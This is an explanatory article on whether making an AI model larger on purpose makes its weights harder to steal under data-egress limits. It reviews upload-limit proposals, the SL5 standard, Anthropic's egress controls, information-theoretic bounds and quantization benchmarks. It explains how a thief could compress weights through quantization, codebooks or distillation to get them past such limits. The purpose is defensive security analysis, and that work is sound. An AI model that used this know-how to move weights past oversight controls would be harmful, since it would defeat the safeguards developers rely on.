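# Does inflating a model's parameter count make its weights harder to steal?

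## Why would a larger model be harder to steal?

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine what it can do. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own hardware, without the developer's monitoring or the filters that block dangerous requests. Developers of the most capable models therefore work hard to prevent exfiltration, the unauthorized copying of the weights out of their control.

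Model weights take up far more room than most other secrets. A password or a private email is tiny, while the weights of a leading model can run to terabytes. If a developer caps the amount of data that can leave its data center each day, a thief needs more time to get a larger file out. The developer could therefore make the model larger than its capability requires, purely so that copying it takes longer. Whether this works depends mostly on compression, because a thief needs only enough data to rebuild a useful model, and that may be much less than the full file.

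### Parameters, files and egress limits

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns the text so far into lists of numbers, multiplies these by large tables of numbers (matrices), and predicts the next token. Each entry in the tables is a parameter, or weight, and "weights" also commonly refers to the file that stores them. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model divides many of its parameters into blocks called experts and uses only a few experts for each token, so its file can be very large without a proportional increase in computation per token.

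Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes. One trillion parameters at 16 bits make a file of 2 terabytes. An egress limit is a cap on how much data may leave the data center in a given time. Write S for the size of the file that a thief has to move, and R for the outgoing rate that the thief can actually use. The time to copy is then

T = S / R

Suppose, for illustration, that R is 100 gigabytes a day. The 2-terabyte file then takes 20 days to transfer. A developer who notices such thefts within a week would have time to stop the transfer, but one who takes three months would notice only after it had finished.

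A thief has no reason to move the file as it stands, though. Researchers who want to run models cheaply have developed several ways to shrink them:

- Quantization stores each weight, or group of weights, with fewer bits.
- Pruning removes weights, layers or experts from a trained model.
- Low-rank factorization replaces a weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones.
- Distillation trains another model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of the first.

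All of these methods tend to reduce capability somewhat, and recovery training, which is further training after compression, can repair part of the damage. The degree of compression can be measured in bits per parameter, b, which is the size of the compressed file in bits divided by the number of parameters the model had before compression. A trillion-parameter model at b = 2 occupies 250 gigabytes, which would take two and a half days to copy out at the rate above.

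### The case for limiting uploads

In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt explained the reasoning behind egress limits, which cap the data leaving a developer's servers. He started from the fact that model weights are unusually large for a secret. At best, a developer could cap total uploads so tightly that an intruder who controlled every inference server (the machines that run the finished model) still couldn't get the weights out.

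However, the same cap applies to the developer, which must send the model's answers to its customers if it sells access. If those answers totaled thousands of times the size of the weights, any cap high enough to serve customers would also let a thief take the weights. The argument therefore depends on the ratio between the total size of the answers and the size of the weights. Greenblatt's central claim is that this ratio is probably not extreme for a lab's most capable model.

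Greenblatt starts from the Chinchilla scaling laws, under which a developer gets the most capability from a fixed training budget by training on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. He then argues that a lab expecting its best model to process vastly more tokens in use than in training would generally do better to spend more on training a better model. He therefore expects the model to process at most ten or a hundred times as many tokens in use as in training, and possibly fewer than in training.

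Chinchilla training for a model with one trillion parameters would take 20 trillion tokens. If the model also writes 20 trillion tokens over its working life, at roughly 16 bits each, it sends out 40 terabytes, compared with 2 terabytes of weights. On those figures alone, a lifetime cap on outgoing data would not protect much. But most of the tokens a model processes are prompts, which don't need to be sent back out, and much of its intermediate reasoning can stay inside too.

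The text that has to leave can also be compressed. Greenblatt proposes training a weaker model, whose theft would matter less, to imitate the strong one, and keeping a copy on each side of the boundary. Where the weak model predicts the next token well, the strong model's choice takes almost no data to transmit. His optimistic estimate is 0.1 bits per token, which would shrink 20 trillion tokens to 250 gigabytes, an eighth the size of the uncompressed weights.

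The figure of 0.1 bits per token was hoped for rather than measured. For the Redwood Research post, Fabien Roger ran a small experiment in which he fine-tuned a small model on a bigger model's outputs and measured how well it predicted further outputs. The result was below 1 bit per token, but the post considers 0.1 unlikely without further measures, such as training the big model to be more predictable. The difference matters in Greenblatt's example of a hypothetical GPT-6 whose weights compress to 100 terabytes and which writes a short book for every person on Earth. The 8 billion books would take up 10 terabytes at 0.1 bits per token, a tenth of the size of the weights, but 100 terabytes at 1 bit per token, the same size as the weights.

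Greenblatt, who notes that he is not a security expert, gave about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force a thief to break in physically. He gave about a 60% chance to the weaker claim that compressing outputs and restricting uploads is a useful line of defense.

In the post, Greenblatt remained concerned that an intruder able to run code in the data center could compress the weights before sending them, which he expected would gain "some constant factor". He thought distillation on the developer's machines was less promising for the intruder, because it would occupy many processors for a long time and would not be clearly easier than training a model independently.

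Compression by a constant factor is a minor problem for a defender whose margin is several orders of magnitude. A defender who adds parameters to create a margin needs them to compress no better than the original ones. If compression divides every model's size by eight, a model ten times larger is still ten times larger after compression. If the added parameters compress better than the original ones, the larger model shrinks by a larger factor and loses part of its size advantage when an attacker compresses the weights to steal them.

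Greenblatt later became somewhat less optimistic about the strategy because models had started to shrink. OpenAI's o1-mini produced about 220 tokens a second, and he guessed with very low confidence that it had around 100 billion parameters in total. At 16 bits that is 200 gigabytes, or two days at the illustrative rate. Models that reason at length before answering also write many more tokens, so developers have a reason to keep each token cheap and the model small. He thought the change was less bad than it looked, since users typically do not need to receive the reasoning and it can stay in the data center. Still, the original argument had relied on commercial incentives to make the best models big. Those incentives now favored smaller models, so a developer who inflates a model on purpose has to pay extra to do so.

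### Limits tied to model size

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same logic. It sets out controls for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 RAND Corporation report for protection that could plausibly hold off the top-priority operations of the world's most capable state hackers. Every system that handles the weights sits inside a "Weight Enclave", an isolated part of a network that itself has no outside connections. Hardware at the edge of the enclave limits how fast data can leave, and this limit is meant to hold even if every other defense fails and nobody notices the attempted theft.

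Thiergart and colleagues propose that organizations set the cap according to model size and their own threat model, so that moving the weights out would take unacceptably long. They leave the actual thresholds as an open question. They state that this approach assumes the protected models are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and that organizations need other controls where this is not the case. The assumption is easier to meet here than in Greenblatt's setting, because the main use they have in mind is a lab automating its own research, with no public customers to serve.

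Because the cap depends on model size, a developer who enlarged a model could either keep the same cap, so that copying the weights takes longer, or loosen the cap and keep the same copying time. Either way, the calculation should use the compressed size. The control refers only to "model size", and a developer who took that to mean the size of the file on disk would set the cap too high. A larger model would also be harder for the developer to work with, since any transfer above the cap, including moving the weights to another site, has to be made on encrypted physical media.

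Anthropic has limited the bandwidth of outbound traffic (egress) in some form since May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules. Its announcement described "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" and said that limiting outbound traffic could turn the size of the weights into a security advantage. The limits work partly by making unusual bandwidth use detectable, so that security systems can block the traffic. Anthropic expected to tighten them over time, until copying the weights before anyone noticed became very difficult. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's fuller account, calls the control experimental and presents it as a step toward keeping weights on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection, if that becomes necessary.

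The control has stayed in place since. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that the limits make copying "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect, and it repeated the wording in its April risk update on Claude Mythos Preview. In both documents, Anthropic excludes nation-state attackers with novel methods from the threats its protections can handle. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a second-hand account from ai.rud.is, egress limits were still among ten listed controls in August. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without indicating which six, so an outsider cannot tell whether the egress limits carry one. None of these descriptions gives the rate R, so nobody outside the company can work out T.

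Anthropic is also working to reduce R. In the October 2026 updates to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it reports that it has built prototype environments for air-gapped work and plans to run inference in isolated environments soon. In the formula, cutting R to a tenth increases the time as much as multiplying S by ten, and it does not require a larger model.

### Enlarging a model on purpose

Greenblatt's post, the SL5 bandwidth control and Anthropic's descriptions of its egress limits all take model size as given, and none proposes adding parameters for security. Greenblatt comes closest when he remarks that MoE models might improve the ratio because they tend to have more parameters, but that extra size is a by-product of a design that developers choose for other reasons.

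Larger models take longer to copy, but enlarging a given model would not necessarily protect it, because a thief might be able to shrink it. When a developer trains a bigger model to get a more capable one, the additional parameters presumably contribute to that capability, so a thief who discards them loses some of it. If the developer inflates the model deliberately, however, a smaller model could have had the same capability. It is uncertain whether a thief who holds only the large model could produce a comparably small one, and how much effort that would take.

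A single ratio captures how much of the added size survives compression. Let the original model have N parameters and compress to b(before) bits for each, giving a file of N × b(before) bits. The enlarged model has k times as many parameters, where k is the inflation factor, and compresses to k × N × b(after) bits. Dividing the second file size by the first gives the net size gain:

G = k × (b after / b before)

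With the usable rate unchanged, G is also the factor by which the copying time grows. Take a trillion-parameter model that compresses to 2 bits per parameter, and enlarge it tenfold:

| Model | Bits per parameter (b) | Compressed file | G | Copying time at 100 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1 trillion parameters | 2 | 250 GB | – | 2.5 days |
| Enlarged, 10 trillion | 2 | 2.5 TB | 10 | 25 days |
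| Enlarged, 10 trillion | 1 | 1.25 TB | 5 | 12.5 days |
| Enlarged, 10 trillion | 0.2 | 250 GB | 1 | 2.5 days |

In the last row, the enlarged model is no harder to steal than the original, although the developer still has to train, store and run ten times as many parameters. If b fell below 0.2 bits, the enlarged model would be quicker to steal than the original. b can be less than 1 bit per parameter because it is an average over all the parameters the model started with, and pruning can leave many of them out of the file.

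These numbers are meaningful only if both files restore the same capability. Almost any model will fit into a file of almost any size if the user accepts enough damage. S therefore has to be the smallest file known to restore a stated share of the model's capability, and G has to compare the two models at the same share. Suppose someone compresses both models in the table to 2 bits and reports a gain of 10. If the original has lost 5% of its score on some test and the enlarged model has lost nothing, the comparison is unfair, because a thief could compress the enlarged model further before it lost as much. If it reached the same loss at 0.5 bits, the true gain would be 2.5.

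The choice of test also matters. A compressed model may keep its score on short factual questions but lose the ability to carry out long programming tasks, so a thief who wants it for programming would need a larger file than the factual score suggests. A file that restores the model only to the level of a freely downloadable one is of little use, however small it is.

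## Do extra parameters hold extra information?

How far an enlarged model can be compressed depends on the information in its extra parameters. A model's parameters may together hold so little information that a far smaller file could reproduce them, even if deleting any one of them would do some damage. The amount of information limits how small the file can get, and how that information is spread over the parameters affects how hard it is to reach that limit.

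### Spread and amount

Multiplying a 1,000-by-10 matrix by a 10-by-1,000 matrix gives a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix with a million entries, typically none of them zero. But every row is a mixture of the same ten rows, which means the matrix has rank 10. Anyone who has the two thin matrices, which together contain only 20,000 numbers, can rebuild the full one. At 16 bits per number, the full matrix takes up 2 megabytes and the thin pair takes up 40 kilobytes, or 0.32 bits for each entry of the full matrix.

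The redundancy is in the relations between entries, so checking the entries one at a time would not reveal it. None of them is zero, and setting half of them to zero would badly distort the matrix. Mixing the rows and columns with a random rotation would change almost every entry but leave the rank at 10.

An untrained model is a more extreme case. Developers fill its weights with numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short seed into a long stream of random-looking numbers. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* that the architecture and the seed then specify the whole network, however large it is. Any ordinary compression program would treat a trillion such weights as 2 terabytes of noise, although a short script could regenerate them. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) note in *Requential Coding*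 that a model with billions of parameters must still be highly compressible after training on only a few examples. Yet its weights are typically neither low-rank nor mostly zero, and rounding them too coarsely changes what the model does.

Standard linear algebra recovers the two thin matrices from the big one, but no practical method recovers the seed from the output of a good pseudorandom generator. The usual measures of information don't reflect this difference because they assume unlimited computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure based on what an observer with limited computation can learn from data, under which the output of a pseudorandom generator counts as random. A thief also has limited computation, so it matters whether an inflated model is more like the matrix or the seeded noise.

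### Description length

A model's description length is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reproduces it. No algorithm can compute this number in general, so researchers can only bound it from above by compressing the model. If a 250-gigabyte file decodes to the model, the description length is at most 250 gigabytes plus the size of the decoder.

The least data a thief must take is the length of the shortest description of any model with the same capability. The compressed size S is an upper bound on this minimum, and a better compression method lowers S without changing the minimum.

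One upper bound on the information in a model's weights is the number of parameters times the bits stored for each. This bound grows with the inflation factor k unless the bits per parameter fall. Prequential coding gives a different bound, which ignores the weights and measures how much the model learned from its data.

### Counting what a model learned

Prediction and compression are closely linked. If a model gives the next token a probability p, an encoder can store that token in log₂(1/p) bits, so a token with a probability of one half costs 1 bit and a token with a probability of one in a thousand costs about 10. Prequential coding uses this to send a training dataset and a trained model together:

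1. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained models, the same training procedure and the same random seed.
2. The sender encodes the first batch of training text using the model's predictions. These are poor, so the batch costs many bits.
3. The receiver decodes the batch, and both sides train their copy on it. The two copies stay identical.
4. They repeat this for every batch. Later batches cost less because the model predicts better.
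5. At the end, the receiver has all the text and also the trained model, although nobody sent a single weight.

The total code length is the area under the training loss curve, where the loss is the average number of bits per token. Most of those bits encode the text. Subtracting the number of bits the finished model would need to encode the same text gives an estimate of the model's share. Suppose four batches take 10, 7, 5 and 4 bits to encode during training, and the finished model could encode each of them in 4. The total is 26 bits, of which 16 are for the text and 10 are the model's share. A model that learned nothing would have a share of zero, however many parameters it had.

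To see what happens when a developer adds parameters but no data, Finzi and colleagues' derivation is useful. It starts from the formula behind the Chinchilla scaling laws, which gives the loss of a model with N parameters after D tokens of training:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the part of the text that nobody could predict. The second term is the shortfall from having too few parameters, and the third is the shortfall from having seen too little text. The constants A, B, α and β come from fitting real training runs. During a single run, only the third term changes. When one subtracts the final loss from the loss at every earlier point and adds up the differences, E and the N term cancel, and for long runs what remains is approximately

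B × β / (1 − β) × D^(1 − β)

Under this approximation, the bound on a model's information does not depend on its number of parameters, so a model ten times larger trained on the same text has the same bound.

The formula describes the loss well only once a run is well under way. Untrained models of all sizes start with about the same loss, so a larger model that ends with a lower loss has improved by more than the formula implies, and its true share may be somewhat larger. Adding parameters could therefore raise the bound, though it need not, and the argument gives no reason to expect a tenfold rise.

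More seriously for a thief, nobody can decode a model from the estimate, because the subtraction produces only a number. Qiu and colleagues call the estimate a heuristic for that reason. The full prequential code can be decoded, but it includes the whole dataset, and for the 100-million-parameter models they tested, it was longer than the uncompressed 32-bit weights.

### Why information may grow more slowly than size

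Finzi and colleagues wanted to explain why larger language models generalize better, meaning why their loss on new text stays so close to their loss on training text. They derived a limit on the gap between the two. Its main ingredient is a complexity term, which is the size of the compressed model divided by the number of training tokens:

C ≈ (N / D) × b × ln 2

Here b is bits per parameter, and the factor ln 2 converts bits to nats, the unit of the loss. A model whose description is short relative to its training data has little room to memorize quirks, so its performance should carry over to new text. Under Chinchilla scaling, N/D stays at about 1/20 as models grow, so C can fall only if b falls. At 3 bits per parameter, C is about 0.1.

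Finzi and colleagues gave two reasons to expect b to fall. One was their prequential estimate for Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters whose training data and intermediate checkpoints are public. The estimated information grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, N (6 × 10⁵ × N^0.5, with an uncertainty of 0.1 in the exponent). The scaling formula alone, with β = 0.37, gives growth proportional to D^0.63. A model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, would then contain only about three to four times as much information.

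For the Pythia models, the estimate was higher than the size of a quantized file, so it did not show that they would compress further. The estimate falls below the quantized size at roughly 20 to 30 billion parameters. Extending the fit to a trillion parameters gives about 75 gigabytes, or 0.6 bits per parameter. This goes far beyond the data, and the method does not produce a compressed file, so the figure only indicates how far apart the amount of information and the size of the weights could be. It also assumes that training text grows in proportion to the model, whereas a developer who inflates a model purely for size need not add text.

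The other reason concerns the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves as the weights move in each direction. If the loss curves steeply in a few directions and is nearly flat in the rest, most rounding errors do little harm. Finzi and colleagues considered a quantization method that randomly rotates the weights before rounding them. This spreads unusually large values over many weights, so the rounding grid no longer has to cover a few outliers. Spreading information more evenly can therefore make a model easier to compress, even though it makes individual weights harder to delete.

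In their derivation, the bits needed per parameter depend mainly on

log₂( Tr(√H) / √(N × Q) )

where H is the Hessian, Tr(√H) is the sum of the square roots of its eigenvalues (the curvatures along its main directions), and Q is the increase in loss that the user will accept. If Tr(√H) grows more slowly than √N, larger models need fewer bits per parameter.

There is little evidence for that condition. Finzi and colleagues measured the curvatures of one model, with 70 million parameters, and found that most were close to zero. They concluded that Tr(√H) grows more slowly than N, but measurements at a single size can't establish a growth rate. The formula also requires Tr(√H) to grow more slowly than √N, which is a much stricter condition. The quantization method in the proof takes too much computation to run. Larger models do tend to be easier to quantize with practical methods, but the Hessian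 argument does not yet explain how much easier.

### Requential coding

Prequential coding uses most of its bits to record the exact wording of the training text, even though many other texts would have taught the model the same things. In July 2026, Qiu and colleagues introduced requential coding, which records only enough information to recreate some text that teaches the model equally well.

The method uses two models that start from identical weights. The teacher trains on real data in the normal way. The student is the model that the code will describe, and it trains only on text that it generates itself:

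1. At each step, the student generates a numbered series of candidate training batches, using a pseudorandom generator with a known seed. Anyone with an identical student can recreate any candidate from its number.
2. The encoder accepts one of the candidates, using a rule under which the accepted batches follow the same distribution as text written by the teacher.
3. The encoder writes down the number of the accepted candidate.
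4. The student trains on that batch, the teacher trains on more real data, and the process repeats.

The finished code is the list of numbers. Each number takes roughly as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the teacher and the student, which measures how much their predictions differ. If the two models agree completely, almost any candidate will do and the number needs almost no bits, so the code grows only when their predictions differ.

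Two refinements shorten it further. The first averages the teacher's weights over recent steps, so the student doesn't have to follow random fluctuations. The second occasionally pauses the student, resets the teacher to the student's weights, and trains the teacher on real data until it recovers its earlier loss. The new teacher typically differs less from the student than the old one did.

Qiu and colleagues first tested the method on 100-million-parameter models trained on 2 billion tokens of character-level web text, small grayscale images, or web text in ordinary tokens. The method used one to two orders of magnitude fewer bits per token than prequential coding. All three codes were below 4 bits per parameter, and well below for the character-level text and the images. For language models trained in Chinchilla proportions, the code was close to 1 bit per parameter. The number of bits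 per parameter also fell steadily as models grew, so the total code length increased more slowly than the parameter count.

In the experiment closest to deliberate inflation, Qiu and colleagues took the final loss of the smallest model as the target and measured how many bits each larger model needed to reach it. The models had between 1.7 million and 247 million parameters on the character-level text and the images, where each teacher trained on 5 billion tokens. On ordinary web text, they had up to a billion parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens. The larger models needed fewer bits in total, even as the parameter count grew by around two orders of magnitude. Larger models learn more from each token, so they reach the target sooner and the encoder has less to record. Combining the predictions of up to eight models with 77 million parameters each also shortened the code, even though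 it added parameters.

Bits per parameter fell by a larger factor than the parameter count grew, so the net size gain G was below 1. If a thief could use requential coding, a larger model would be slightly quicker to steal than a smaller one with the same loss.

The experiment is direct evidence against the assumption that more parameters must mean more information, but it has limits. The larger models also use more computation to encode and decode, and Qiu and colleagues think it plausible that smaller models would compress further given the same amount. Equal loss also doesn't guarantee equal capability. And a billion-parameter model is small compared with the multi-terabyte models that developers are trying to protect.

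### Could a thief use the short code?

Qiu and colleagues calculated the length of these codes without writing them. They drew training text directly from the teacher and added up the divergences. This took about 2.33 times the computation of an ordinary training run, and writing a code takes far more.

The encoder needs the student's starting weights, the training procedure and the teacher at every step. It also has to search about 2^KL candidates to find one to accept. At 1 bit per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, the average divergence is 0.05 bits per token, so a batch of 524,288 tokens, a size that Qiu and colleagues used, has a divergence of about 26,000 bits. The encoder would have to generate around 2^26,000 candidate batches for each training step, which is impossible.

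The encoder can make the search manageable by splitting each batch into smaller blocks and sending a separate number for each, but every number adds some overhead, which makes the code longer. The table applies Qiu and colleagues' formulas to this example, assuming the divergence is the same for every token.

| Tokens per block | Candidates per block | Code length (bits per parameter) | Encoding cost (training runs) |
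|---|---|---|---|
| 524,288 | 2^26,000 | 1.0 | Impossible |
| 200 | About 1,000 | 2.2 | About 700 |
| 100 | 32 | 3.1 | About 23 |

At 100 tokens per block, a thief would need as much computation as 23 training runs to get a code of about 3 bits per parameter. Ordinary quantization compresses the finished weights to 4 bits or fewer per parameter with minor losses and very little computation. Real divergences are uneven, and because the search grows exponentially with divergence, the blocks with high divergence would push the totals higher.

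Decoding is much easier. The decoder needs the starting weights, the training procedure, the seed and the list of numbers, but neither the teacher nor any real data. It regenerates each accepted batch and repeats the student's training, which takes about as much compute as one ordinary training run. If the model is inflated tenfold and trained on the same number of tokens, that run takes about ten times as much compute as training the original. A thief would need computing resources on the developer's scale.

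Requential coding works well because the teacher improves along with the student and stays only slightly ahead of it. A thief who has only the finished weights lacks this series of improving teachers. If the thief used the finished model as the teacher from the first step, it would be far ahead of the untrained student, and the gap would make the code longer. The code would also describe a newly distilled student, not the stolen model itself. Greenblatt's objection to distillation on the developer's machines, that it would occupy many processors for a long time, applies here with much more force.

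Qiu and colleagues write that compressing the finished weights directly is already challenging and becomes "increasingly intractable" as models grow and the information spreads over more parameters. This is the best theoretical argument for inflation, because extra parameters may add little or no information and still make the information harder to extract. The smallest file a thief can produce would then stay much larger than the smallest file theoretically possible.

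A better compression algorithm could defeat a defense that depends on this gap, but the thief would need it before copying the weights out. Stolen encrypted data is different, because the thief can store it and wait for a way to break the encryption. The developer needs the gap to hold only for as long as the model is worth protecting.

### How much can a parameter store?

Several groups have tried to measure how much information a parameter can hold. In 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on made-up biographies with random details such as birthdays, universities and employers. Because the facts were random, they could calculate exactly how many bits each contained. Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times in varied wording, and none exceeded 2.3. After 100 exposures,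 they stored about 1 bit per parameter. When the researchers rounded the weights of models filled to capacity to 8 bits, the models kept all their knowledge. Rounding to 4 bits with the method they used left only about 0.7 bits per parameter.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random sequences of tokens. These have no patterns to learn, so any improvement in predicting them must come from memorization. As the dataset grew, the amount memorized rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the additional bits went unused.

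The measured number of bits per parameter depends on the setup. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the random-token test by retraining an existing model with 2.2 million parameters and got 3.95. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.78 for small models that had to memorize random labels, and describes this as storage achieved rather than an upper limit.

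These figures are upper limits on what a model can memorize, so multiplying one by a model's parameter count doesn't give the smallest possible file size. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model could memorize at most 450 gigabytes, and one with ten times the parameters could memorize at most ten times as much. Morris and colleagues define capacity as the most that a model memorizes across all the datasets they try, and their small datasets left much of it unused.

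A model's capacity is a poor guide to how much information it holds. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights attached to a fixed model, to do three-digit addition. At 2 bits per parameter, its 2.2 million parameters could have held more than 4 million bits. Ordinary fine-tuning stored only about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and reinforcement learning stored about 57. These figures exclude the general skill of addition.

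Allen-Zhu and Li apply the same reasoning to larger models. They note that once a model has learned everything in a fixed dataset, making it bigger adds no knowledge, so the knowledge per parameter falls toward zero. For example, a set of their biographies covering 10 million people contains about 516 million bits of knowledge, or 65 megabytes. By their results, a model with about 290 million parameters can learn nearly all of it, at 1.8 bits per parameter. A model ten times larger, trained on the same biographies, would still hold about 516 million bits, at 0.18 bits per parameter.

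Real text contains an open-ended set of facts, and few models learn all of them. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models 1,400 factual questions, ranging from common knowledge to very obscure details. Across 93 models with downloadable weights, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. Newer models were no better than older ones of the same size. Li argues that a fact such as the year a contest began can't be worked out from other knowledge, so a model has to store it, and storing more facts takes more parameters.

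This is the strongest evidence that extra parameters hold extra information, but it comes from models that different companies trained on different data, and larger models generally get more data. It therefore does not show what happens when a developer enlarges a model without changing its training text. The larger model would probably remember some rare facts that the smaller one missed, and a file that preserved them would need more bits. A thief who wanted only the smaller model's capability could do without those facts. Li also distinguishes facts from skills such as reasoning, which newer models fit into fewer and fewer parameters. Someone who wants a model that can write software may find obscure facts the easiest part to give up.

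## How far can quantization shrink a model?

Unlike requential coding, which needs a record of the whole training run, quantization needs only the finished weights and often takes hours at most. Companies use it to serve models more cheaply, so researchers have measured in detail how much it degrades them. Their results are the best guide to b, the number of bits per parameter that a thief would have to move.

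### Rounding to a grid

The simplest method takes a group of weights, finds the smallest and the largest, and places evenly spaced levels between them. With b bits per weight there are 2^b levels, and the spacing is

step = (largest − smallest) / (2^b − 1)

The file then stores the number of the nearest level instead of the weight itself. If six weights run from −0.60 to 0.90, 4 bits give 16 levels, 0.1 apart. 2 bits give only four levels: −0.60, −0.10, 0.40 and 0.90.

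| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.60 | −0.23 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| 4 bits | −0.60 | −0.20 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 2 bits | −0.60 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

Quantizing to 4 bits changes no weight by more than 0.04, but quantizing to 2 bits turns three different weights into the same number and flips the sign of two of them.

Much of the damage comes from the one large weight, 0.90. Without it, the four levels would be about 0.3 apart instead of 0.5. Quantization methods therefore give each small group of weights its own grid, so that an outlier affects only the weights in its group, or rotate the weights first to spread the outliers out. Storing the grids takes extra space. One 16-bit scaling factor for every 128 weights adds 0.125 bits per weight, so "2-bit" rounding takes about 2.125 bits per weight.

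### Making the errors cancel

Rounding each weight to its nearest level changes the weights as little as possible, but it doesn't necessarily minimize the change in the layer's output, which is what matters. GPTQ, a 2022 method, reduces that change by rounding the weights one after another and adjusting the remaining ones to make up for the errors so far.

Suppose a layer has two weights of 0.4, the only available levels are 0 and 1, and the two inputs are always equal. When both inputs are 1, the correct output is 0.8. Rounding each weight separately turns both into 0, so the output is 0. GPTQ also rounds the first weight to 0, but it makes up for the 0.4 lost from the output by adding 0.4 to the second weight. The second weight becomes 0.8 and rounds to 1, so the output is 1. This leaves the second weight further from its original value than rounding it to 0 would, but reduces the output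 error from 0.8 to 0.2.

This works only when the inputs tend to rise and fall together. GPTQ finds which ones do by running a small sample of text, the calibration data, through the model. It then looks for rounded weights Ŵ that keep the average of ‖(W − Ŵ)x‖² small, where W is the original matrix and x is an input to the layer.

GPTQ works well at 4 bits and fails at 2. A common measure of the damage is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) reports that GPTQ raised the perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, from 11.0 to 12.0 at about 4 bits, 15.2 at about 3 bits and 358 at about 2 bits.

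Newer methods do more to avoid the errors that matter most. GPTQ limits the error in each layer's output but doesn't account for how later layers use that output. *Model-Preserving Adaptive Rounding* (Tseng, Sun and De Sa, 2025) introduced YAQA, which weighs each error by its estimated effect on the model's final predictions. This brought the predictions about 30% closer to the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. Collecting the statistics for YAQA took about 30 GPU-hours for a model with 10 billion parameters, or about one GPU-hour with a faster version.

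### Codebooks

A grid can't go below 1 bit per weight, because even a choice between two levels takes one bit. Vector quantization can go lower by storing groups of weights together. It builds a codebook, a numbered list of typical groups, and replaces each group in the model with the number of the closest entry.

If every group has d weights and the codebook has K entries, the cost is

bits per weight = log₂(K) / d

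Identifying an entry in a codebook of 65,536 entries takes a 16-bit number. If each entry stands for eight weights, that is 2 bits per weight. With 256 entries it falls to 1 bit, and with 16 entries to half a bit. The file must also include the codebook, which takes up about a megabyte if it has 65,536 entries. That matters little if millions of weights share it.

Codebooks also lose less than grids at the same number of bits, because their entries can sit where groups of weights occur. Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond 4 bits*, measured the squared error at 2 bits per weight as a share of the weights' squared size. On Llama-3.1-8B, after rotation, an ordinary grid had an error of 25%. Placing the four levels as well as possible reduced it to 11.8%, and a codebook of eight-weight entries reduced it to 8%. For independent weights that follow a bell curve, as rotated weights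 nearly do, the information-theoretic minimum is 2^(−2b) at b bits per weight, or 6.25% at 2 bits.

Codebooks are therefore already close to the limit for reproducing the weights. Large further gains at 2 bits would have to come from preserving the model's behavior, either by choosing harmless errors or by repairing the damage with more training. The same formula gives a minimum error of 25% at 1 bit, 50% at half a bit and 87% at a tenth of a bit. Only weights with strong patterns, rather than ones that look random, could have lower errors than these.

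Some of the methods that go below 1 bit first reduce the weights to signs, +1 or −1. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BTC-LLM*, then apply a codebook of sign patterns. If a pattern covers 16 signs and there are 4,096 patterns, for instance, each 12-bit number stands for 16 weights, or 0.75 bits per weight. In *NanoQuant* (2026), Chong, Kim and colleagues instead replace each matrix with the product of two thin matrices of signs, plus two lists of scaling factors. For an m-by-n matrix and thin matrices of width r, the cost is

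bits per weight = (r + 16)(m + n) / (m × n)

A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with r = 1,008 costs exactly half a bit per weight.

### Results on dense models

Even Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest dense models with downloadable weights, loses little accuracy at 4 bits. In *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024) compressed it with a variant of GPTQ. Its score on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, fell from 87.4 to 87.2. Its average on a set of harder tests fell from 48.7 to 48.2, and its score on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, fell from 86.8 to 85.1.

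*QTIP* (2024) also compressed the same model to 2 bits, using a method that encodes weights in long sequences instead of small groups. Tseng and colleagues later combined QTIP's code with YAQA and a short round of recovery training, and got better results on the smaller Llama models. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text and average scores on easy multiple-choice tests. The tests differ between the 405B model and the others, so only comparisons within a model are meaningful.

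| Model | Bits per weight | Perplexity | Multiple-choice average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (*QTIP*) | 8 to 16 (original) | 1.70 | 73.5 |
| | 4 | 1.79 | 73.3 |
| | 2 | 3.29 | 72.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Tseng and colleagues) | 16 (original) | 3.52 | 67.7 |
| | 4 | 3.67 | 67.7 |
| | 2 | 4.82 | 67.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tseng and colleagues) | 16 (original) | 6.50 | 69.8 |
| | 4 | 6.56 | 70.1 |
| | 2 | 7.60 | 66.4 |

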